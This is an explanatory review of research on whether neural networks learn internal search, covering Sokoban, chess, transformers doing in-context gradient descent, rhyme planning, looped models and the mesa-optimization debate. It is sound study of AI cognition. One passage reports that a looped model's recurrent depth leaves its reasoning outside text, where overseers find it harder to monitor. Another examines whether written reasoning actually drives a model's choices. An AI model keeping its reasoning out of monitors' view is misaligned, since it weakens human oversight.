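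The network uses a different mechanism to choose between two open paths. On each square, the channels for different directions inhibit one another, so the strongest tends to suppress the rest. In a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down, both routes appeared at almost equal strength. Within two moves, the slightly stronger one eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the weights between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

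The network learned all of this from training on rewards. The inhibition between directions appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four other networks trained from different random starting points had similar channels and kernels.

### Whether the Sokoban network compares candidates

This network meets the definition of search because it represents more than one path and checks whether each is passable, and the result affects which path the agent follows. The intervention at the wall is the strongest evidence, because it changed only how the network evaluated a path, and the network then kept a path it would otherwise have rejected.

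This search is limited, however. The candidates are pieces of a route for one box, and nobody has found the network comparing complete plans for all four boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target, which a comparison of complete plans should have ruled out. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan for no good reason.

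The network also evaluates routes crudely. The researchers set its memory to contain two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The agent chose the longer route because it ran straight into the target and arrived with a higher activation. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the agent chose the short one. In effect, the network picks whichever path connects first and most strongly, which is normally the shortest because all paths grow at the same speed.

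The procedure works on boards much larger than those in training, but it has limits. On a 40 × 40 level, the activations fade after 10 to 15 squares and the network never completes the path. Strengthening the recurrent weights lets the same network solve the level. A table of memorized responses to 10 × 10 boards couldn't be extended in this way, so the network must have learned something like a general method for building paths.

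Sokoban suits this method unusually well because the network's grid lines up with the board and each push moves a box one square, so the weights can represent a push as a shift by one square. A different architecture might learn something else.

### What strong chess does and doesn't reveal

Chess lacks this geometry, and chess networks are much larger. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained plays strongly without an external search algorithm, but it may still look ahead internally. It trained on about 15 billion evaluations from 10 million games, so it had a great many patterns to learn from. Jenner and colleagues note that the Leela network they studied is similar to this transformer in design and strength, so whatever happens inside Leela may also happen inside the transformer.

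Strong play doesn't prove that a network searches, either. A rating averages over thousands of positions, and in most of them a sensible-looking move is good enough. Even in tactical positions, a network can recognize a familiar sacrifice from the arrangement of the pieces. To find positions where pattern recognition wouldn't be enough, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded every one that a smaller version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, since there was no reason to expect its activations to represent the best line. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

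In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. Leela's transformer has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test whether the activations for h4 affect the network's output before any piece has moved there.

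They tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, that strongly affected Leela but barely affected the smaller network. Then they ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move reduced the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the target of the first move, patching the most sensitive other square reduced the odds by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 37%.

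Two further experiments traced where this information goes. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In over 10% of puzzles, blocking that single connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values, was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. When Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from passing on what the piece could do after its third move, the effect was equally large in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond that move. Leela therefore represents the future move and works out some of what would follow from it.

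A small probe identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. These puzzles aren't typical of chess. In 83% of them, Black's reply lands on the square White has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

### Whether the chess network chooses by comparing lines

There is evidence that Leela considers several lines. Cruz also found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms for different distances, though the way it does this varies greatly from position to position. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, an online reply to Jenner and colleagues, disputes that Leela has learned to search. Even if Leela considers several lines, it searches only if its evaluations of them determine its move.

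The puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong are a useful test of this. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of them by applying the network's output stage to earlier layers, which shows the move it would have chosen at each point. In 97.0% of these puzzles, when Leela is run separately on the positions after the correct move and after the move it plays, it gives the first a higher chance of winning. A program that compared those two values would therefore almost always have chosen correctly. The single pass that picks the move either did not make that comparison or did not use it.

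Some of the puzzles the network failed were very basic. In 45.6% of the failed puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. Yet the network was still looking ahead on the puzzles it failed. Probes could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and blocking the connection in layer 12 still made the correct move less likely.

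The training objective also doesn't explain the failures, because it would have favored the winning move if these positions had come up in training. Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the tree search that Leela learns to imitate, and on average 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move.

Leela's look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on its move, and habits can override it, so it falls short of a search whose result decides the move. Leela may still compare lines in many positions, but nobody has yet shown that making a rival line look better or worse changes its choice the way changing the wall did in Sokoban.

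### Working backwards through a tree

Both of these networks are too complicated to explain completely. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a much simpler network, a six-layer transformer, to find the path from the root of a small binary tree to a given goal, with the tree's edges listed in random order.

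Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and the goal is E. The first layer stores each node's parent alongside the node. The next layer looks up E's parent, B, and another layer looks up B's parent, A. These lookups give the path from A through B to E. Interventions on the activations confirmed this backward chaining, which covers one edge per layer.

Tracing back from the goal involves no choices, as in the path-star task, so this isn't search. The network comes closer to search when the goal is too many steps away for its layers to trace the whole path. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it then traces other stretches of the tree in parallel and joins them. It also uses a rule of thumb, favoring the children of the current node and marking down dead ends that aren't the goal. The networks that Saparov and colleagues trained on graphs with several routes into a node had to learn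 the more general method of merging sets of reachable nodes.

Studies of larger networks could therefore mistake backward chaining for search. Even if a network never compared candidates, a probe would find future steps in its activations, an intervention would change its path, and extra layers would extend its range.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Some networks may be optimizers even though they don't compare candidates. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers that received pairs of numbers in the prompt and had to infer the linear rule connecting them. For example, the prompt might contain 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, followed by 3 with its output missing. The rule is y = wx, and the task is to find w, which is 2.

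Starting from a guess such as w = 0, gradient descent repeats this update:

w ← w + η Σ_j (y_j − w x_j) x_j

The term in brackets is the current error on example j, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for 3 is 3. The second step raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and the third raises them to 1.75 and 5.25. Each step halves the remaining distance to the correct answer, 6.

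A simplified attention layer can carry out such a step exactly. Starting from w = 0, the prediction for a new input x is

η Σ_j y_j (x_j · x)

Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer by hand, trained another in the ordinary way, and found that the two made almost identical predictions. Deeper networks behaved as though they were taking several steps of a slightly improved version of the method. The group's follow-up, *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023), extended the idea to transformers that predict the next element of a sequence.

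The formula for one step of gradient descent has the same form as the similarity vote for in-context parity. The outputs of a single layer therefore fit a step of gradient descent and a weighted vote among examples equally well. The two descriptions differ only with more layers, where each layer has to correct the errors left by the one before.

Whether this makes the transformer a learned optimizer depends on how strictly the term is defined. For each new prompt, the transformer reduces the squared error on the examples in that prompt. Hubinger and colleagues regard gradient descent as an optimizer when it trains a network, so it would be odd not to call it one when it runs inside a network. But the network needs only the error on each example and never has to compute the total squared error, so it's debatable whether it represents its objective explicitly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension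 Kernels* accepts that there is an argument for calling this mesa-optimization, but objects that it isn't agentic behavior. The objective is to fit some numbers, and the network takes no actions to bring anything about.

At each stage, the network has one estimate of w and uses the derivative to determine which way to move it. It never compares discrete candidates, such as w = 1 and w = 3, and doesn't need to because the error changes smoothly with w, whereas no such slope connects two routes around a wall.

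## Search in language models, in hidden states and in written reasoning

A language model can compare alternatives inside a single forward pass, in hidden states (internal activations) that it feeds back through its layers, or in text that it writes and then reads. Anyone can read a written comparison, but it may not determine the answer. Comparisons in hidden states are harder to detect, and most of the evidence for them comes from one narrow task, writing rhymes.

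### Why writing reduces the need for internal search

Suppose a model has to compare three plans, and evaluating each one takes four steps that depend on one another. In a single pass, the model has to fit those steps into its layers and evaluate all three plans in parallel, which takes roughly three copies of the same mechanism in its weights. If it can write out its reasoning, it can evaluate the plans one after another with the same weights, and each pass does only a small part of the work.

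*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. If a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps, the model has to write some of them in its chain of thought.

Ordinary pretraining may not add much pressure to plan internally either. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model needs to represent the noun before it can choose the article. But if it wrongly predicts "a" in training, teacher forcing supplies the "an" anyway, and the mistake adds only one token's error to the loss.

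However, some tasks don't let a model plan in writing. A model writing a rhyming couplet must end the second line on the right sound, but it writes no text between the lines in which to plan that ending.

### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, handles this. They trained a more readable replacement for parts of the network, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced which features influenced which others.

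Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before it wrote the second line, the sound of "it" had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

When Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed "rabbit" inside the model, it wrote a different sentence that led up to "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time, and it usually changed the rest of the line to fit. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

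This is good evidence that the model plans in at least some poems. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their stand-in model didn't capture some of these features or because the original model doesn't always plan.

The rhyming result is weaker evidence of search. The model represents two candidates, but nobody has shown that it evaluates them, for example by working out whether a sensible sentence could end in each word. The rhyme may activate both words and the mention of a carrot may strengthen "rabbit", without the model comparing them. A test like the one at the Sokoban wall would make "rabbit" look unusable and check whether the model switched to "habit". Suppressing "rabbit" removes the candidate itself, so it doesn't test whether the model evaluates candidates.

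### Replications in open models

Four studies in 2026 looked for the same planning in models with public weights and reached different conclusions, partly because they changed activations in different places. If the first line ends in "fright", the model can attend to that word when it produces the rhyme. Changing the activations on "fright" should therefore change the rhyme even if the model hasn't planned ahead. Changing the activations at the line break should affect the rhyme only if the model has stored something there that it uses later.

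Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without this change. The words before the rhyme changed too, as when one model's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters. However, they used whichever position and layer had the largest effect, and steering on the last word could work by changing which sound the model later looks up.

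Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning, which requires an internal representation that causes the model both to produce the planned word and to write a context that prepares for it. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In a task that required choosing between "a" and "an", the largest model reliably wrote "an" when the coming noun required it, and suppressing the features for that noun made the model do worse. The smallest models always predicted "a".

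In couplets, by contrast, the Qwen3 models started the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before it made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did.

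*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) is the clearest test of which position in the text holds the planned rhyme. It covers models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time, and five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, and both models kept relying on the rhyme word itself. As with the Sokoban probes, the probe's success didn't show that the network used the information.

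Four small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, also gave a negative result in Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026). Injecting a word at the line break usually made it the first word of the new line without changing the rhyme. Replacing everything the model had computed at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin thinks this limits where the original finding applies but does not refute it.

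Interventions at the line break have therefore worked well in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B. Size alone can't explain why, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma. And in Gemma, Ma and Rui changed a rhyme sound rather than a pair of competing words. Requiring a line to end in "-ight" narrows the choice of words but doesn't involve comparing "night" with "light". All the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025.

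### What a 2026 model can do without writing

Newer models can do much more before they write anything. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, published online in September 2026, reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks in which the model was told to begin its reply with the final answer. Astra scored 100% on a task that requires up to ten lookups in a row. It solved 78% of chess puzzles and 70% of Tower of London puzzles, which involve planning a sequence of moves, but only 31% of Sudokus and 15% of KenKens, which are similar to Sudokus but add arithmetic.

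One would expect this pattern if a model can follow a chain internally more easily than it can try out alternatives. But the tasks also differ in difficulty and familiarity, and a network can solve many chess puzzles by recognizing patterns, so one can't tell from the scores alone whether Astra searches.

Astra can also use positions that contain no reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so the gain presumably comes from hidden computation at the extra positions.

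The same tests suggest that Astra can solve half of the tasks of a given length, where that length is somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour of a person's time, but this estimate is very rough. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the calculation adds ten hypothetical harder ones and assumes a score of zero on each. Without these additions, the estimate for tasks with short answers rises from about 19 minutes to 2.5 hours.

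In an informal test the same month, Subramani wrote 24 new prompts, many of which chain several facts together. In one, the model has to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then give the element with that atomic number. Astra always got this right without writing any steps, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, got it right 30% of the time. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when Subramani described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, and to 20% when he also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five such steps and Sol's at two or three.

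Most of these steps have a single result, so they involve no search. Finding the farthest-downstream capital might require comparing several cities, but a model could also remember the answer.

### Passing hidden states through the same layers

Astra may not be doing all this in one pass through its layers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI built the model with "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer, which runs hidden states through the same layers more than once. The report says this leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language, where it is much harder to monitor. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited how far the looping goes.

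Subramani suspects that even a little looping helps a lot. A model may identify the inventor a question refers to only in a late layer, after the layers that store facts about inventors. An ordinary pass can't return to those layers, but a looped model can run them again. It can also carry forward much more information than a single written token can hold. This is a guess, because Astra and Sol presumably differ in many other ways.

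In theory, a hidden state that a model feeds back can represent many branches of a search at once, as the work on continuous chains of thought showed. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, looked for search in a trained model, Huginn-0125. It has 3.5 billion parameters and a block of four layers that it applies repeatedly. If R is this block and C is the set of layers that produces the output, then

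h_i = R(h_{i−1}) and p_i = softmax(C(h_i))

where h_i is the hidden state after i rounds and p_i is the probability the model would give each possible next token if it stopped there. Huginn's developers trained it with randomly varying numbers of rounds, so its output layers can work from the state after any of them. Cui and Ye could therefore read the model's current answer directly, without training a probe.

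The experiment used 260 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 30 rounds per question and results averaged over 25 orderings of the options. One question was what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish. At first the four options were about equally likely, then "fish" became the most likely, and finally "echinoderm" overtook it.

Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three rounds in a row, another later did the same, and the second was the final answer. This happened 32% of the time, and accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the others. The option the model dropped was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time.

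The model also settled faster when the wrong answers were obviously unrelated to the question. The paper's abstract reports that this shortened exploration by 54%, but in its main text the harder versions took 54% more rounds than the easy ones. That would make exploration on the easy ones about 35% shorter. When none of the options was correct, the model stayed uncertain through all 30 rounds.

### Whether shifting probabilities amount to search

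The leading answer can change without the model trying an answer and rejecting it. Suppose that similarity of meaning gives "fish" a score of 2 immediately, while factual knowledge adds 0.5 to "echinoderm" in each round. "Fish" leads for three rounds, the two tie in the fourth, and "echinoderm" leads after that. This would count as backtracking under Cui and Ye's definition, but one kind of evidence only took longer to accumulate. Likewise, equal probabilities at the start may mean that the model hasn't computed anything useful yet, not that it is exploring.

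The higher accuracy may not be due to backtracking, because the questions on which the model backtracked may differ in other ways from those on which it didn't. A better comparison would measure accuracy on the same questions before and after the leading answer changed. Only 52% of these changes ended on the correct answer.

The model could still be searching, because it may evaluate each of the four candidates, for example by checking whether a starfish fits the definition of an echinoderm. To show this, researchers would have to find that evaluation in the hidden states, alter it for one option, and see the choice change. The questions also supply the candidates, so the experiment can't show whether the model generates alternatives of its own. Cui and Ye note that nobody has tested whether larger looped models, or models doing open-ended tasks, behave the same way.

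### Search trees in written reasoning

Written reasoning makes candidates easy to find, so researchers can focus on whether a model uses them. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against one another. Players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose this game because models are less likely to have memorized it than chess.

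They could analyze only 14 of the models, because the companies behind the other 13 provide only summaries of the reasoning. The 14 include DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. Nearly all of them date from 2025, and the tournament included no late-2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Another model, GPT-5, converted 9,696 pieces of reasoning into trees. If a player considers two moves and imagines two replies to the first, the tree has two branches, and the first branch splits in two. On 140 examples that a person had also converted, GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly 75% of the time, and most mismatches were small.

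Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also won more at higher effort settings, which made its trees larger. The benefit seems to come from considering more first moves, not from looking further ahead. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of first moves, depth no longer predicted the win rate. The models looked between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead on average, counting each player's turn as a move. Earlier researchers estimated that human players look 4 to 6 moves ahead, though they inferred this from the players' choices instead of reading it from a record.

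To find out whether the deeper branches affected the choice, Chen and colleagues scored positions with a simple formula, h, that mainly counts unfinished lines for each side. They then gave each position s a value that mixes its own score with the values of the positions after it. When the opponent is to move, this is

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ · min V(s′)

where s′ ranges over the positions after each reply in the tree. When the model is to move, the minimum becomes a maximum. With γ = 1, only the ends of the branches count, and with γ = 0, everything after the first move is ignored.

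For example, suppose move A leads to a position that scores 5, but the model has written down a reply that lowers the score to −3. Move B scores 2, and the worst reply lowers it to 1. A player who uses the whole tree chooses B, while one who ignores the replies chooses A.

The best value of γ was close to 0 for every model that could be fitted. When the two extreme versions predicted different moves, the version that ignored deeper branches was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree version on 512.

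In three models, Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of the reasoning and had the model choose again:

| What they deleted | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| The final decision and everything about the most discussed rejected move | 0.0% to 1.2% |
| The final decision and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5% to 4.5% |

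The text about the chosen move clearly matters, whereas the deeper analysis hardly does once the model has written it. The deeper analysis may still have been useful while the model was writing it. A model may look three moves ahead, decide that a move is strong, and say so in a paragraph that mentions only that move. Deleting the analysis then leaves that judgment in the text. A more direct test would change the outcome of a deep branch, for instance from a win to a loss, and let the model continue.

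Ignoring deep branches can also be sensible. A model that writes down only one or two replies may have missed the best one, and Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned not to rely on distant positions that they predict unreliably. The formula h also detects some danger without looking ahead, such as an opponent who is about to win with three in a line and an open fourth square.

These models probably do search in writing, by the definition used here, since they list candidate moves, judge them and choose one. The search is mostly one move deep and doesn't account for every choice. Without any text about the chosen move, the three models still played it again 40% to 68% of the time, so they could often reach it some other way.

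### Where written backtracking comes from

Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning often abandon a line of thought and try another. DeepSeek drew attention to this in 2025 with R1-Zero, which learned mainly from rewards for correct answers, without worked examples of reasoning. As training went on, it wrote longer solutions and began to reconsider earlier steps.

However, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found similar self-correction in DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting model, so the behavior wasn't entirely new. Pretraining text contains many examples of people changing their minds, which a base model can imitate.

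*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this head start matters. The researchers gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen already checked its work and backtracked at times, and it improved much more. Llama caught up when the researchers first trained it on examples of such behavior. This worked even when the examples ended in wrong answers, so Llama had apparently lacked the habit of backtracking rather than knowledge of the solutions.

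This fits with how reinforcement learning works, since a reward can strengthen backtracking only if the model sometimes backtracks. But reinforcement learning can do more than make an existing behavior more frequent. For example, it took the Countdown model of Qin and colleagues beyond the search algorithm the model had learned to imitate. The Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models all date from late 2024, and longer training of stronger models could produce kinds of search that their pretraining didn't supply.

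Reinforcement learning could also encourage planning that a model never writes down. Without teacher forcing, a model that learns from its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, such as an "a" where the next noun needs "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this might put more pressure on models to plan ahead, but they didn't test it.

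## Where learned optimizers should emerge, and how the predictions have fared

Hubinger and colleagues chose to rely on theory instead of examples when they set out the conditions for learned optimizers in 2019. They expected learned optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and thought that producing one earlier would take an artificial setup. If the Sokoban network that compares paths counts as a learned optimizer, they were too cautious. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports that this network has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The 2019 account of which tasks favor search has held up better, although one of its main arguments is in dispute.

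### Dividing the work between training and running

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, one for each time an optimizer halves the set of possibilities. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They hypothesize that reaching a given level of performance requires a minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the network's own computation on each input.

Their toy model has N kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total. Producing a network that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of them, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

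(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this total largest. One more bit of search helps in every situation, while one more bit of tuning helps in only one. So more search is worthwhile as long as each additional bit of it costs less than N bits of training.

For example, suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) = 100x². With 200 situations, the best network does 1 bit of search and gets 49.5 bits per situation from tuning. With 1,000 situations, it does 5 bits of search and gets 7.5 from tuning. With 2,000, it does 10 bits of search and has nothing left for tuning, while a network without search would get only 5 bits per situation.

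This model is hard to apply because N counts situations with nothing in common. A fixed parity on a hundred bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs but a single rule, so N is 1. Chess positions share many patterns, so N must be far smaller than the number of positions, but nobody knows how to measure it. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the definition is vague, since an environment can be varied in its details but uniform in its broad features. The model also leaves out their own point about reachability. Even if 5 bits of search would be best, gradient descent may never reach it if a half-built search is useless.

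### Short programs and limited capacity

The other main argument in the 2019 paper is that search is a compact way to encode a complicated policy. Suppose a maze has 1,000 junctions with two exits each. A list of the right turns takes 1,000 bits and works only for that maze, whereas a general maze-solving algorithm stays the same length however large the maze is. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training favors short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general maze solver even from a single maze.

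A larger network can represent more algorithms, including searches, but it also has more room to store heuristics and so less need to compress them. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, calls the first effect "algorithmic range" and treats limited capacity as a pressure towards compact solutions. The best conditions for search would then be few weights and plenty of computation, which a recurrent network provides by reusing the same weights.

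They expected limits on running time to have the opposite effect, because applying a ready-made heuristic is faster than searching. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer. This seems doubtful for tasks without patterns that a heuristic could exploit. A circuit can carry out T steps of a program with roughly T log T gates, while a full table of answers for n-bit inputs has 2ⁿ entries. If a search takes far fewer than 2ⁿ steps, its circuit is therefore smaller than the table.

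According to the paper, text written by humans might also encourage search, because predicting people who plan may require machinery for planning, which a network could then reuse for its own choices. The paper also says that a tree search outside the network should reduce the benefit of having one inside. Leela's engine already includes a tree search, so Leela is a less favorable case for learned search than a network that plays alone.

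Hubinger and colleagues' most specific prediction is about chess. They thought that a DQN, a network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each action, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well under reasonable limits on computation. Ruoss and colleagues' chess model comes close to being such a network, but it learned from Stockfish's evaluations, so Stockfish had done much of the searching before training began. Nobody has shown that this model or Leela's network chooses its moves by comparing lines of play, so the prediction is neither confirmed nor refuted.

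### What a search costs

Ivan Vendrov argued against the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). He points out that the shortest program is often extremely inefficient. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, may be the shortest sorting program. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights of a computation whose size is fixed in advance. Vendrov's example is a network that runs 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Any operations it uses to examine candidates are unavailable for computing a better answer directly.

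Suppose such a network has three options at every step and looks five steps ahead, so it has 3⁵ = 243 endpoints to evaluate. If it has 5 billion operations in total, it can use at most about 20 million per endpoint, and fewer once it has worked out what the endpoints are. The search is worthwhile only if 243 crude evaluations, made five steps ahead, lead to a better choice than one evaluation of the current position that uses 243 times as much computation as each of those.

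Search can take much less computation than this, depending on the task. A network that kept only the two most promising positions at each step would make 27 evaluations in total. In a two-player game, a program that examines the best moves first can skip every line that can't change the result, which leaves as few as 35 endpoints. But it has to finish some lines before it knows which others to skip, which is difficult in a single pass.

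The work of searching shrinks most when different routes lead to the same place. A Sokoban box has 1,024 possible sequences of five pushes, but they end on at most 36 squares. A network with a few numbers for each square can track all of these squares at once. Likewise, when a prompt lists a graph, the network has no more places to track than the graph has nodes. In chess, different sequences of moves lead to the same position much less often. This may be why the clearest evidence of search inside networks comes from Sokoban and graphs, although the networks used for those tasks are also much easier to study.

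Vendrov's second objection is that gradient descent doesn't favor short programs strongly enough to make up for the extra computation that search requires. He thinks it favors weights with small magnitudes, which is different from favoring weights with a short description. For example, a typical random square matrix can have small entries but no description shorter than itself.

He allowed for exceptions. Randomized mazes may offer no shortcut that competes with search, so even a weak preference for simplicity could be enough to make a network learn search. Evolution may also differ from gradient descent, because a genome is too small to specify a brain in detail, and this limit favors compact designs. This difference weakens the common comparison between learned optimizers and humans.

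### Search guided by heuristics

One reader asked Vendrov why a network must use either pure search or none, since it could learn heuristics that make its search more efficient. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree. But he wouldn't call a network very search-like if it took only a few steps to improve an excellent starting point, because most of the work would have gone into producing the starting point.

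johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that critics were picturing an unrealistically clumsy kind of search, which generates whole plans and throws most of them away. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store doesn't do that. She looks for a free hour in her calendar, since time is her tightest constraint, and then picks a store near wherever she will be. Similarly, someone in a maze can ignore the walls for a moment and use the straight-line distance to the exit to decide which corridor to try first. Dropping constraints in this way produces useful heuristics for many different problems, so a network could generate them as needed instead of storing each one.

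johnswentworth also argues that search is useful on parts of a problem. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first find one from Los Angeles to Sacramento by the same method. This favors a single routine that accepts any goal. Another reader, Thane Ruthenis, added that agents in the real world keep meeting problems unlike any they have met before, for which they can't have memorized a response.

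Vendrov wrote that the post had moved him "substantially" towards expecting something like A*, which uses estimates of the remaining distance to decide which path to extend. But he thought the argument about reusing one routine applied only to recurrent networks, since standard transformers would need a separate copy of the routine for each use. That restriction matters less if leading models now run hidden states through the same layers more than once, as Fortune reported that GPT-6 Astra does.

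He didn't change his mind about short programs. He argued that if large models had short descriptions, engineers should be able to shrink one like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 or more, but in practice performance collapsed after a factor of about two. He and Lucius Bushnaq discussed this without settling it. Bushnaq answered that a factor of two is already a lot, and described unpublished mathematics suggesting that networks with fewer independent features occupy a larger region of good weight settings, so training is more likely to find them.

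Part of this disagreement is about what counts as search. johnswentworth counts any process that can take a goal from a broad class and return a plan that achieves it. Vendrov pointed out that this seems to include solving equations by elimination, which compares no candidates. A network could therefore fulfil johnswentworth's prediction without comparing candidates, and Vendrov's argument about how much computation search takes applies only to search that does compare them.

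### A test with knapsacks

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, which expects networks to mix heuristics with fragments of search, proposes a test. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to find the most valuable selection that a bag of limited capacity can hold. The standard exact method fills in a table. If best(i, c) is the highest value possible with the first i items and capacity c, then

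best(i, c) = max[ best(i−1, c), best(i−1, c − wᵢ) + vᵢ ]

where wᵢ and vᵢ are the weight and value of item i. (If the item doesn't fit, only the first option applies.) Each entry compares leaving the item out with putting it in, so the method is a search through partial selections. The post predicts that networks trained on small knapsack problems won't rediscover it. One reader expected the opposite, provided that the network had enough layers.

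*KNARsack* (Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on knapsack problems with up to 16 items and a capacity of up to 16. A network trained only on final answers found the exact best selection in 38.5% of test problems at the upper end of that range, though most of its individual decisions were right (F1 score 0.889). A pair of networks, one trained to fill in the dynamic-programming table and the other to read the answer from it, solved 90.6%. With 32 items and a capacity of 32, the first network solved none, while an improved version of the pair solved 51%. No version solved any problem with 64 items and a capacity of 64.

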